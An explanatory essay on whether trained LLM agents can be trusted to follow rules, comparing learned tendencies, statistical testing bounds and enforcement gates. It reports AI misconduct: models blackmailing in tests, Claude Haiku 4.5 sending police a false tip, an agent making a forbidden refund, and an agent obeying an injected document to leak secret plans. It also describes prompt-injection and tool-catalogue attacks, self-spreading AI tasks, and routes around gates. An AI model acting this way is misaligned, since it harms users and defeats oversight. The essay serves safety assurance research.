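The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on close imitations of a test could fix the test score without improving results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only other released model with this training, later sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, though nobody has shown that the training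 was connected to that incident. Still, a buyer who sees a near-zero score should ask whether the developer trained on tasks like those in the test.

### A model that complies only where it was trained

A model that scores high in training may also fail completely elsewhere. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) shows how this can happen, using small models built for the purpose.

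Researchers labelled the same multiple-choice questions either "A" or "B" and fine-tuned a model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model played each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on A rose to 63%. Accuracy on B fell to zero, although the questions were identical, because the model now always played Alice. Three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

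Frequent retraining did not solve the problem in a second experiment, where the labels were years and each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions improved the answers for 2025, and further training on 2026 questions improved those for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at 0% throughout.

The researchers put these flaws into the models on purpose, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces them. They do show that two models can behave alike on the training tasks, and so earn the same reward, but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose one purchasing agent always respects R1, and another respects it only with the kinds of supplier that appear in training. Both earn full reward, so if training is to produce the first agent, something other than the reward must favour it, such as the model's earlier training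 or a more varied set of tasks.

### The softmax argument

Even perfect results on the training tasks would not make a violation impossible. Softmax, the formula that turns token scores into probabilities, gives every token with a finite score a positive probability at any temperature above zero. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive, including for the sequence that requests a $15,000 payment. Training can lower the scores behind that request, but not to minus infinity.

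The argument is correct but establishes very little. Suppose a model has 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, its highest and lowest scores never differ by more than 20, and the forbidden request takes 30 tokens. At temperature 1, each token then has a probability of at least exp(−20)/100,000, and the whole request has a probability of at least about 10⁻⁴¹¹. A risk of that size has no practical importance. The softmax makes a violation possible, but it does not explain why Yu's trained agent still broke a rule in one episode in ten, a rate that reflects what the model had and had not learned.

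Operators can also avoid the argument's premise by running the model at temperature zero or sampling only from the few most likely tokens, which gives many sequences zero probability for a given input. But the model's scores determine which tokens remain, and an unusual email can make the forbidden payment the most likely output. An outside program can instead remove certain tokens regardless of their scores, in which case the guarantee comes from that program, as it does with a gate.

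Barzdukas and colleagues prove a related result for whole patterns of behaviour, in an idealised model where training only shifts weight between fixed patterns. If wᵢ is the weight of pattern i, rᵢ its average reward and r̄ the average reward over all patterns, the score underlying wᵢ changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The weight of an inferior pattern tends to zero but never reaches it, because the pressure against the pattern shrinks with its weight. With two patterns, once the bad one is rare, halving its weight again takes about as much additional training as the entire run so far. More training of the same kind is therefore a slow way to remove a rare violation, since the model seldom produces the behaviour that the training has to penalise.

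### Limits on the average

Some training methods include an explicit limit on violations. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses actions step by step, earns rewards and incurs costs. The aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost per episode at or below a budget d. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the framework to text by treating each next token as an action and harmful behaviour as a constraint violation.

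If training keeps the expected cost per episode within a limit, that also limits how often violations occur. Suppose each violation costs 1 and the expected cost is at most 0.01. Then at most 1% of episodes can contain a violation, because each such episode adds at least 1 to the total cost. This bound applies to the average across episodes, so the probability of a violation in a particular episode can be higher than 1%.

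A limit on average cost also does little to limit how bad a single violation can be. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within its budget of 25. Similarly, a purchasing agent whose average overspend must not exceed $100 per episode can overspend by $10,000 in one episode out of every hundred, provided it doesn't overspend in the other 99.

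Training often fails to keep even the average cost within budget. The usual method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ while the measured average cost is over budget. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. On the easiest task, the three algorithms that earned the most reward had average costs of 47 to 52 against a budget of 25. One algorithm met the budget with an average of 19, but it earned about a ninth as much reward, and its average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 139. Across the three tasks in this comparison, the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

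Methods aimed at the worst episodes did not solve this on the easiest task either. As Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints, the robots stopped earning reward before the worst episodes came within budget. On two tasks where robots had to run within a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget and kept the reward high. The outcome seems to depend on whether an agent can regularly do well and stay safe in the same episode. These results come from simulated robots, but they suggest that training will work least well where the task conflicts with a rule.

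*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, similarly concludes that constraints on expected cost can't certify any single action, but that training with them reduces unsafe proposals and therefore reliance on intervention at run time. Yu's drop from 39.2% to 8.8% is an example of the same benefit in a language model agent.

### What would have to be true for a bound

To bound the average violation rate in real use, a company needs a reliable estimate of the rate on a known mix of episodes and a limit on how far real use departs from that mix. If no kind of episode is more than k times as common in real use as in the mix, the violation rate in real use is at most k times the measured rate. For example, a measured rate of 0.1% and a k of 3 give a bound of 0.3%.

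A value for k is hard to justify. If a certain trick appeared in one test episode in 10,000 and a supplier uses it in one real episode in ten, k is at least 1,000 and the bound rises to 100%, which makes it useless. If the trick never appeared in the mix, as with the 2027 questions, no finite k is large enough. OpenAI treats it as a central open question how well measurements of a model's behaviour generalise to unfamiliar situations.

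A bound for every single episode needs more. It would be enough to know that similar circumstances lead to similar violation probabilities, and to have tested a case close to every circumstance that might arise. But "close" is hard to define for an agent that reads free text, since "you may place the order" and "you may not place the order" differ by one word and have opposite meanings.

The remaining option is to forbid violations at every step instead of limiting their average. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on building networks under strict rules, notes that this amounts to restricting the agent to a set of safe actions in each situation. Violations are then impossible, provided that something can determine the safe set and remove every other action, which is the role of a gate for an agent that spends money.

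### The case for relying on learned tendencies

A gate can enforce only the rules that someone has written down. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder. Few people would have thought to write a rule against that, but an agent with good judgement would not need one. Judgement also helps with rules that depend on meaning, such as R3. A model that understands why the ceiling price is secret has some chance of recognising a new way of revealing it.

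There is some reason to expect models to have that understanding. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso's view that models absorb human values from the vast amount of human writing they learn from. If so, models have less to learn in later training, because a written principle can refer to ideas they already understand, such as harm. Kutasov and colleagues' advice dataset supports this, since training on a small number of conversations changed how the model acted in a very different setting.

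Garriga-Alonso also argues that developers can fail many times, learn from the mistakes and still be all right. That is reasonable when the failure is an order that goes $900 over budget, as long as somebody notices. It is less reassuring when one failure would be ruinous, or when the agent's own report hides the failure.

A very low violation rate may also be enough for a company. Suppose a trained agent breaks a rule once in 10,000 orders and each violation costs $2,000 on average. The expected loss is 20 cents an order, far less than paying a person to check each one. Companies accept comparable risks from their employees, whose compliance nobody can prove either. But the company has to know that the rate is one in 10,000 and that no supplier has found a way to raise it.

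The people who train these models don't treat low violation rates as guarantees. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail and sabotage tests does not guarantee safety in all situations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. If Hubinger is right, a company can reasonably rely on a learned tendency today but has to re-examine it with each new model.

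## How tight a bound can testing give?

A company that relies on a learned tendency has to measure it, and the best possible result is a test with no violations. After n independent runs without a violation, the company can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 3/n. A bound of about 1% therefore takes 300 clean runs, and a bound of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The bound holds only for the conditions of the test, which is a serious weakness when the other side of a deal decides what the agent reads.

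### From a clean record to an upper limit

Let p be the agent's violation rate, averaged over the mix of episodes in the test. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a small probability α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α at 5%, 300 clean runs give a limit of 0.99%. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is close to ln(1/α)/n. At this α, ln(1/α) is ln 20, or 2.996, which rounds to the 3 in 3/n.

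The 95% confidence level describes the testing method rather than any particular agent. An agent that breaks a rule in more than 1% of runs has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. But a company that tests twenty versions of an agent, each with a violation rate just over 1%, can expect about one of them to pass by luck. The company also has to fix the number of runs in advance or use bounds that stay valid whenever it stops testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses bounds of this kind, which need a somewhat larger sample.

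If the test does turn up violations, the upper limit is the value of p at which that many violations or fewer would have probability α. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit. These are the approximate numbers of runs needed at 95% confidence:

| Limit to establish | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
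| 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

A looser standard requires far fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies in simulation, calculates that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

Clean records are also a poor way to compare two agents. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines whether training on secure code makes a certain security flaw rarer. Two thousand runs per model typically contain no flaw, which puts both models' flaw rates below 0.15% but doesn't show whether the training helped. The paper instead makes the flaw more common by reversing the change that training made to the token scores, counts the failures under that amplification, and works back to the original rate. This gives an estimate of the rate rather than just an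 upper limit, but it depends on the failure rate responding to the amplification in a regular way.

### When 194 runs are fewer than 194

GLM 5.3, the most compliant model in Unfinished-Bench, broke document rules in two of 194 runs with persistence. If those runs were independent, the upper limit on its violation rate would be about 3.2%, three times the measured rate.

But the runs came in pairs, because Lee and colleagues wrote two variants of each of 97 scenarios, changing names, amounts and wording but keeping the structure of the task. An agent that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the other correctly too, so the second run adds less evidence than a new scenario would. In the extreme case, where both variants always have the same result, the record amounts to one violation in 97 scenarios, and the limit rises to 4.8%. Lee and colleagues allow for this in their own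 confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios instead of single runs.

The same caution applies to Claude Opus 4.7's clean record in the performance-target benchmark. Eighty independent runs would support an upper limit of 3.7% on its violation rate, but these 80 runs came from 40 scenarios in two versions each, so they may not be independent. Forty independent runs would support a looser limit of 7.2%.

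If a company runs the same order 300 times without a violation, it gets a 1% upper bound on the violation rate for that order, but no bound for any other order. To bound its average violation rate across all orders, it has to draw the 300 test orders at random from the orders it handles.

### How risk grows with steps and attempts

A small risk at each step adds up over an episode. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each of 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

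An agent's steps are not independent, because each depends on text that earlier steps produced, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* points out. The exact product therefore doesn't apply. Ray notes that the simple sum still does, so the risk is at most 50 × 0.1% = 5% no matter how the steps depend on one another. The risk may be much lower if violations cluster in the same few episodes.

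Testing steps instead of episodes doesn't reduce the testing needed to establish a limit. If the limits for each step are added up, keeping a 50-step episode below 1% requires a limit of 0.02% per step. Establishing that limit takes 15,000 clean steps, the same number as in 300 complete episodes.

The calculation changes when harm requires several successes and someone can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied dangerous tasks that an agent can complete only by passing a series of milestones. Testers set up the situation at the start of each milestone and run the agent from there. In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in one such task, which was a step towards an AI system spreading by itself.

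Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many more attempts this record allows if the chance of completing the task must stay below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The record can't rule out a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, because an agent with that rate would still have a (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰, or about 2.5%, chance of failing forty times in a row. At that rate, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is about 6 in 100,000.

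What follows depends on what a failure costs:

- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a sequence can start in at most B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the figure to 185.
- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, any four successes are enough. The 1% limit then holds for only 10 attempts.

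An attempt here means one try at one milestone, not a run through the whole task. To keep the risk below 0.01% over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 clean results if failures erase progress and about 16 million if they don't. This gap widens as the number of attempts grows.

A purchasing agent often works with a company database that stores each completed step. Suppose a fraudster needs the agent to register a new supplier, raise an order, record a delivery and release the payment. If the agent refuses to release the payment, the other three steps remain in place, and the fraudster can come back the next day and retry only the payment.

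Even these figures are justified only if the agent's chance of success stays below the tested rate after every possible history, not just on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why with a hidden common cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the fraudster has found a wording that always works. Each of two stages then has a 1% success rate on its own, and multiplying them gives a risk of 0.01%, but the true risk is 1%. The milestone tests also can't show whether the prepared situations resemble those an agent would reach by itself. Earlier research found that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

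### What has to stay the same

A bound from testing applies to real use only if the model, tools, tasks and scoring stay as they were in the test, and all of these tend to change.

According to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), a certificate applies to one combination of model, sampling settings, system prompt and mix of inputs, and anyone who changes any of these has to recalculate it. Even a small change can affect the results. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues sampled one model's responses to one prompt and saw no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 but four at temperature 1. A developer that updates a model behind the same product name therefore invalidates its customers' test results, perhaps without their knowledge.

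*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists altered tool interfaces and outdated entries in an agent's memory among the ways real use differs from a test. It adds that agents cause some of the differences themselves, because their actions change the environment they later act in. For example, a purchasing agent that accepts a high price this month may get a higher quote next month.

A change in the mix of tasks can be just as damaging. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing a range of situations, drawing independent samples from it and calculating confidence limits. In one experiment, they showed models simulated road scenes and asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. From 200 samples per condition, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen2-VL answered correctly between 78% and 88% of the time in clear weather, and between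 3% and 10% of the time in heavy rain. Both intervals are valid, but a buyer who saw only the first could not tell from it how poorly the model performs in heavy rain.

A user cannot tell from the bound itself whether conditions have changed since testing. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated network-traffic classifiers to produce sets of possible labels that would contain the right one at least 90% of the time. In all 12 combinations tested, the sets contained the right label for none of 2,000 traffic samples from a different dataset. The paper recommends monitoring the sets for unusual sizes and recalibrating on data from the new environment. A company with a purchasing agent can similarly draw test cases from its own recent orders and repeat the test after every change.

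### When the counterparty chooses the inputs

Random sampling is least informative when a supplier is looking for a message that makes the agent break its constraint. If one message in 1,000 makes the agent reveal its ceiling price, a test with 300 random messages has a 74% chance of including no such message, but a supplier who finds one can send it in every negotiation.

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, measured something close to this. Their agents had to choose a suitable tool from a catalogue that outsiders could add to. With the original catalogue, four open models chose correctly in 71% to 77% of cases. The researchers then had another model write five misleading entries per round for ten rounds, adapting each round to the agent's previous choice. Some entries carried meaningless credentials such as "[official]", and others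 were near-copies that pushed the suitable tools off the shortlist.

For both kinds of entry, the researchers found with 95% confidence that the agents chose correctly in all ten rounds in at most about 20% of trials. This upper bound is low partly because the agents had to choose correctly ten times in a row, but for the model the researchers examined most closely, it was already down to 50–55% after one round. The attack was weaker when the entries with false credentials did not adapt to the agent's choices, with a bound of 37% instead of 20%. None of the five defences the researchers tried raised the bound for either kind of entry above 50%.

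These figures are upper bounds on how often the agents behave correctly, so they certify that the agents are fragile, but even high figures would not have certified that they were safe. The models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may resist better. The design still shows how to test against an adversary, by specifying what the adversary can do, sampling attacks from that specification, and letting the attack adapt to the agent's responses.

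The result still applies only to the attacks that the researchers' generator produces. Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger generator could lower the ceiling. Chaudhary and colleagues found, with 95% confidence, that a small Qwen model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. They likewise chose their own mix of manipulative instructions, and a supplier could invent an attack that no researchers have included.

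### Bounds for a single prompt

A tester who studies one prompt at a time doesn't need to know the mix of prompts. The model's possible responses form a tree, with a branch for every next token, and the model gives the probability of each branch. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm for that prompt, so it is a guaranteed lower bound and needs no confidence level.

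In one experiment, a small Llama model received a request for bomb ingredients. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response and gave upper bounds of 4% to 5% on the probability of one. With the same computing budget, the tree search gave lower bounds as high as 6 in 10 million, which proved that the model could give a harmful response. But the gap between the upper and lower bounds was still huge, and only the upper bound could support a guarantee that harmful responses are rare.

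A tree can also give an upper bound. For the email experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues used Beaver, a tool that calculates a lower and an upper bound for each prompt, then combined the results for 50 sampled prompts per test. This works for rules whose violations can't be undone by later text, such as a rule against revealing an address. For an agent, though, the tree would have to include everything that tools and suppliers might send back, and nobody knows how likely each reply is.

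### When a model does the scoring

For a rule such as R3, which requires the agent to keep the ceiling price secret, the judge's errors change the limit. Suppose the judge misses 40% of violations and never flags a permitted message. Then 300 runs without a flag support a limit of about 1.7% instead of 1%.

False flags are harder to deal with. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive a correction for both kinds of error. Let s be the share of violations that the judge catches and f the share of compliant runs that it wrongly flags. If the agent's violation rate is p, the judge flags a share of

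f + (s − f) × p

of all runs. With s at 90% and f at 2%, a violation rate of 1% corresponds to a flag rate of 2.88%. A company that wants to show a rate below 1% therefore has to get fewer flags than that, and a perfect agent would still get 2%.

The company estimates s and f from transcripts that people have labelled, so Feng and colleagues lower the threshold further to allow for errors in these estimates. If people have labelled 100 violations and 400 compliant runs, and the judge has scored another 10,000 runs, the threshold drops to about 1.7%, and even a perfect agent would be more likely to fail than to pass. Raising the number of labelled compliant runs to about 750 would give it an even chance of passing.

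By comparison, if people read 300 of the agent's transcripts and found no violations, that would establish the 1% limit directly. So when violations are rare, a judge saves human work only if its false flags are also very rare. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that the lower the model's true failure rate, the better the judge has to be to improve on human labels alone. Their main simulation used a failure threshold of 25%, where judges are much more useful. They also warn that their formula relies on an approximation that can be inaccurate when failures are rare.

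### Certificates as a legal requirement

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that regulators should require statistical certificates before companies deploy high-risk AI. They object that laws such as the EU's AI Act require evidence of safety without stating what failure rate is acceptable. Under their proposal, a public authority sets that rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then has to show by sampling that the upper bound on the system's failure rate does not exceed the acceptable rate. Outside auditors can repeat the test without seeing the model's parameters, and any material update requires a new certificate.

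Separating the two decisions is the best part of the proposal. How many unauthorised payments a society should tolerate isn't a statistical question. Levy and Perl compare it to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents. At present, developers often make this choice themselves without saying so.

The proposed measuring tool, RoMA, suits language model agents less well. It makes small random changes to an input, records how confident the system is in its best wrong answer, and fits a normal distribution to those scores to estimate how often a wrong answer would win. When researchers added random typing errors to text for language models, the scores often didn't fit a normal distribution, which voids the formal guarantee. The estimates could still be close, such as 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, but an error of that size is far too large for certifying rare failures.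 The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, which make up much of the danger for an agent that negotiates with strangers.

Sampling cannot practically establish the failure rate that Levy and Perl borrow from aviation, one in a billion per hour of operation. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. Levy and Perl's final step uses Hoeffding's inequality, a more conservative formula that needs ln(1/α)/(2δ²) samples to establish a limit of δ with confidence 1 − α. For a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, or more than 70,000 years of testing at a million samples a second. Their automatic braking example illustrates the procedure but includes no measured failure rate.

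A regulator could keep the two-step structure and use ordinary violation counts with a modest target. Supporting a limit of 0.1% violations per order takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, which many developers could carry out. The certificate would have to name the model version, prompt, tools, scoring method and source of the test cases, and expire when any of them changed. It would be useful evidence of how the agent handles routine purchases, but not of how it handles a supplier searching for a weakness.

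Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates of this kind are the strongest guarantees attainable for real deployments. That may be right for a model's own behaviour, but a company can also surround the model with software that can be formally verified. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows how much proof can reduce testing. If a proof rules out failure in all but one case in 1,000, testers need to sample only the remaining cases, which cuts the three billion runs to three million. For a rule such as the $10,000 cap, a gate could leave no cases to sample, provided its assumptions hold.

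## Which constraints can a program enforce on every action?

A gate can enforce a constraint without exception if every violation involves an action that the gate can refuse and can recognise from the tool call and its own records. The daily spending cap (R1) and the ban on orders after approval is withdrawn (R2) meet this condition, but the promise to pay within seven days of delivery (R4) does not. Computer scientists have proved which constraints a gate can enforce, but their proofs take the written rule and the gate's information as given.

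### How a gate applies the spending cap

Suppose the agent pays for each order as it places it. The gate keeps a running total, s(k, d), for every supplier k and day d, and lets a payment of v dollars through only if

s(k, d) + v ≤ 10,000.

The gate then adds v to the total. If the agent has already spent $8,700 with a supplier today, an order for $1,300 brings the total to exactly $10,000 and passes. An order for $1,500 would bring it to $10,200, so the gate blocks it and the total stays at $8,700. The agent's reasons make no difference, because the test uses only the supplier, day, amount and total.

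The totals count only payments that went through, so blocked requests don't change them. Each day has its own total that starts at zero, so nobody has to reset it at midnight. R2 needs only one entry in the record, which changes when notice of the withdrawal arrives. From then on, the gate blocks every order.

### Rules that blocking can enforce

R1 and R2 are safety properties, meaning every violation can be detected at a definite point in the sequence of actions and nothing later can undo it. In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that follows a running program and intervenes before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Ray extends this result to agents, whose actions carry data such as amounts and recipients and often cannot be reversed.

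Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning it never lets a violation through, and transparent, meaning it changes nothing as long as the agent's proposals comply. Without the second requirement, a gate that blocked everything would count as a success. Ray's Theorem 1 states that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and a program can determine, from any finite sequence of actions, whether the rule is already broken. The theorem applies only to rules that can be obeyed.

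One half of the proof constructs the gate. Before each action, the gate uses the program to check the past actions plus the proposed one, and it blocks the proposed action if the program detects a violation. Any violation of a safety property happens at a specific action, which the gate blocks, so the agent never violates the property. A compliant agent never proposes such an action, so the gate never interferes with it.

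The other half shows that no gate works for a rule that is not a safety property. For any such rule, there is an endless sequence of actions x₁, x₂, x₃, … that breaks it, even though the agent could still have complied after any finite number of steps. Suppose the agent proposes this sequence. When it proposes x₁, it could still go on to comply, and a transparent gate may not disturb a compliant sequence, so the gate must allow x₁. The same reasoning applies to x₂ and every later action, because the gate decides using only the past actions and the current proposal. The gate therefore allows the whole sequence, which breaks the rule, so the gate is not sound. Ray also shows that deciding at random or replacing forbidden actions with permitted ones does not let a gate enforce any additional rules.

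For example, the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment is never definitely broken, because a confirmation that hasn't arrived after a month may still arrive tomorrow. A gate that blocks the payment to be safe also blocks an agent that would have sent the confirmation, while a gate that allows the payment cannot take it back. A program can enforce the rule by holding each payment and releasing it only together with its confirmation, and the classical theory of enforcement includes such programs. But this doesn't work when the supplier has to receive the money before there is anything to confirm.

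### Why a deadline does not make R4 enforceable

A program can detect a breach of R4's deadline, but a gate cannot prevent it by blocking an action, because the breach occurs when midnight passes at the end of the seventh day. Ray's theorem covers actions that the agent proposes and the gate can withhold. Ray credits Basin and colleagues (2013) with distinguishing such actions from events that a monitor can only observe.

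A company can get closer to R4 with a program that can take actions as well as block them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which a change in the agent's surroundings can trigger a preset action. With such a rule, the program could pay the instalment itself on the sixth day if the agent had not. This works only if the account holds enough money, the payment service is running and the other rules allow the payment. The $10,000 cap would still block a $15,000 instalment.

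Another option is to replace the promise with a condition on an earlier action. The company could forbid the agent to place an order until the final instalment is in escrow, where a third party holds the money and will release it within seven days of delivery. A gate can block an order without escrow, so this rule is a safety property. The drawback is that the company's money sits idle until delivery, and the timing of the payment now depends on the escrow holder instead of the agent.

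### Checking a rule before using it

Before relying on a rule, a company would like software to check it for mistakes. One basic check is whether the rule can ever block anything, since a rule that can't is probably an error. Whether software can always answer this depends on the language used to write the rules.

Ray's Theorem 6 shows that no method can determine in advance, for every rule, whether the rule can be broken if the language includes two counters that a rule can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that carries out one step of a given program with each action and counts as broken when the program halts. Software that could always tell whether such a rule can be broken could also tell whether any program will ever halt, which no algorithm can do. The gate would still work, since each step is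 easy to compute.

Theorem 7 describes a more limited language in which the check always succeeds. In this language, counters can only increase, and each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. Counters for different suppliers do not affect one another. The check may still take a long time, but the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the rule.

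R1 shows why these limits help. Every total above $10,000 has the same consequence, so the software can treat them as one value and has only finitely many cases to check. The suppliers' totals are separate, so checking one supplier is enough to cover all of them. Both R1 and R2 can be written in this language if a trusted clock supplies the day.

Small changes can take a rule outside the class that Theorem 7 covers. If the company wants to subtract refunds from spending, the total has to go down as well as up. A rule that the agent must never spend more with one supplier than with another requires comparing two counters. Some of these rules may still be easy to check, but Theorem 7 no longer guarantees it. That is a good reason to keep spending rules simple, even if this makes them slightly stricter than the company would like.

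### What existing systems check

Several research groups have built gates for agents. The gates differ mainly in how much of the past a rule can take into account. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a rule can pause every bank transfer, check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents including a simulated household robot. They wrote the rules by hand from the benchmark's descriptions of hazards, so the results show what a gate can do with good rules but give little evidence about whether people would foresee the hazards.

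*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that focuses on the order of tool calls. For example, one rule lets a shop's customer service agent open an order only if an earlier call has identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C checks each call while the model is still generating it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different one. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, which the shop's policy forbade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though the policy was in its prompt. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

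*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which also tracks what may have influenced an action. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that links each event to later events that may depend on it. A rule can then block an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, even through a long chain of steps. When a hostile document told a GPT-4.1-mini agent to send out secret merger plans, the agent did so in all five trials, despite a prompt that forbade it. With FORGE, the agent never succeeded in sending them, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

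*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof about the rule's code. A language model turns a request in plain English into a Python function and a set of formal conditions, and separate software then proves that the function meets those conditions. At run time, however, another language model call reads the agent's inputs and outputs and fills in the function's arguments. Even a correct function can therefore give the wrong verdict if that call supplies the wrong recipient or amount.

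These are results from each system's own tests, before and after adding the gate:

| System | What a rule can refer to | Compliance | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Current state, proposed action, run so far | Hazardous tasks carried out: up to 78.6% → 0% | Safe tasks: 58.6% → 54.3% |
| Agent-C, customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier calls, their results, database records | Conformance: 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
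| FORGE, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Everything that may have influenced the action | Successful attacks: 14.1% → 0.9% | Without an attack: 83.7% → 62.5% |
| VeriGuard, Agent Security Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Facts that a language model extracts | Successful attacks: 51.9% → 0% | Under attack: 42.1% → 63.3% |

The tests differ too much to rank all the systems, but Kamath and colleagues compared two of them directly. They ran open models on the same customer service tasks and measured average conformance of 38% without protection, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with their own Agent-C. A gate that works as designed should reach 100% on the rule it enforces, so the compliance figures mostly confirm that the software works. Task success is more informative because the formal guarantees don't determine it.

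The choice of rule can matter more for task success than the choice of system. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE with a stricter policy that blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text. Attacks succeeded in 0.6% of runs, down from 0.9% under the more permissive policy, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its ordinary tasks, down from 62.5%. The more permissive policy checked whether the user had requested the specific action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so the agent could read an untrusted document and still do what the user had asked.

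Progent, another well-known system, applies rules to individual tool calls, typically to give the agent no more access than it needs. According to Ray, Progent's common rules fall within the language that software can always check. CaMeL, also well known, changes the agent's design to separate the plan from the data, so text the agent reads later can supply information for the plan but cannot add steps to it.

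### Routes around the gate and false records

Like Ray's theorem, Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if no relevant action bypasses the gate and the facts the gate relies on are true. FORGE covers only the channels its developers have connected to it, so a program that opens a raw network connection gets past it. In FORGE's own tests on AgentDojo, excluding attacks whose actions it had fully blocked, every remaining successful attack involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. A purchasing agent might bypass the gate by using a second payment tool, or by typing a card number from its memory into a supplier's website. The company can close many such routes at once by keeping the payment credentials away from the agent. FORGE can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so an agent that bypasses the gate has no credentials to pay with.

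A gate can also fail to run. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates that let a call through whenever their own code crashed, to avoid accidentally blocking permitted actions. That is reasonable in an experiment, but for a spending cap it would be safer to block the call, since an attacker who found an input that crashed the gate could otherwise spend without limit.

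The facts may be true when the gate checks them and false a moment later. Suppose two agents each request a $1,300 payment to a supplier that has already received $8,700 today. If the gate checks both requests before it records either payment, each check gives a total of $10,000 and both pass, so the supplier receives $11,300, which is over the limit. To prevent this, even with one shared record, the gate has to check and update the total in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

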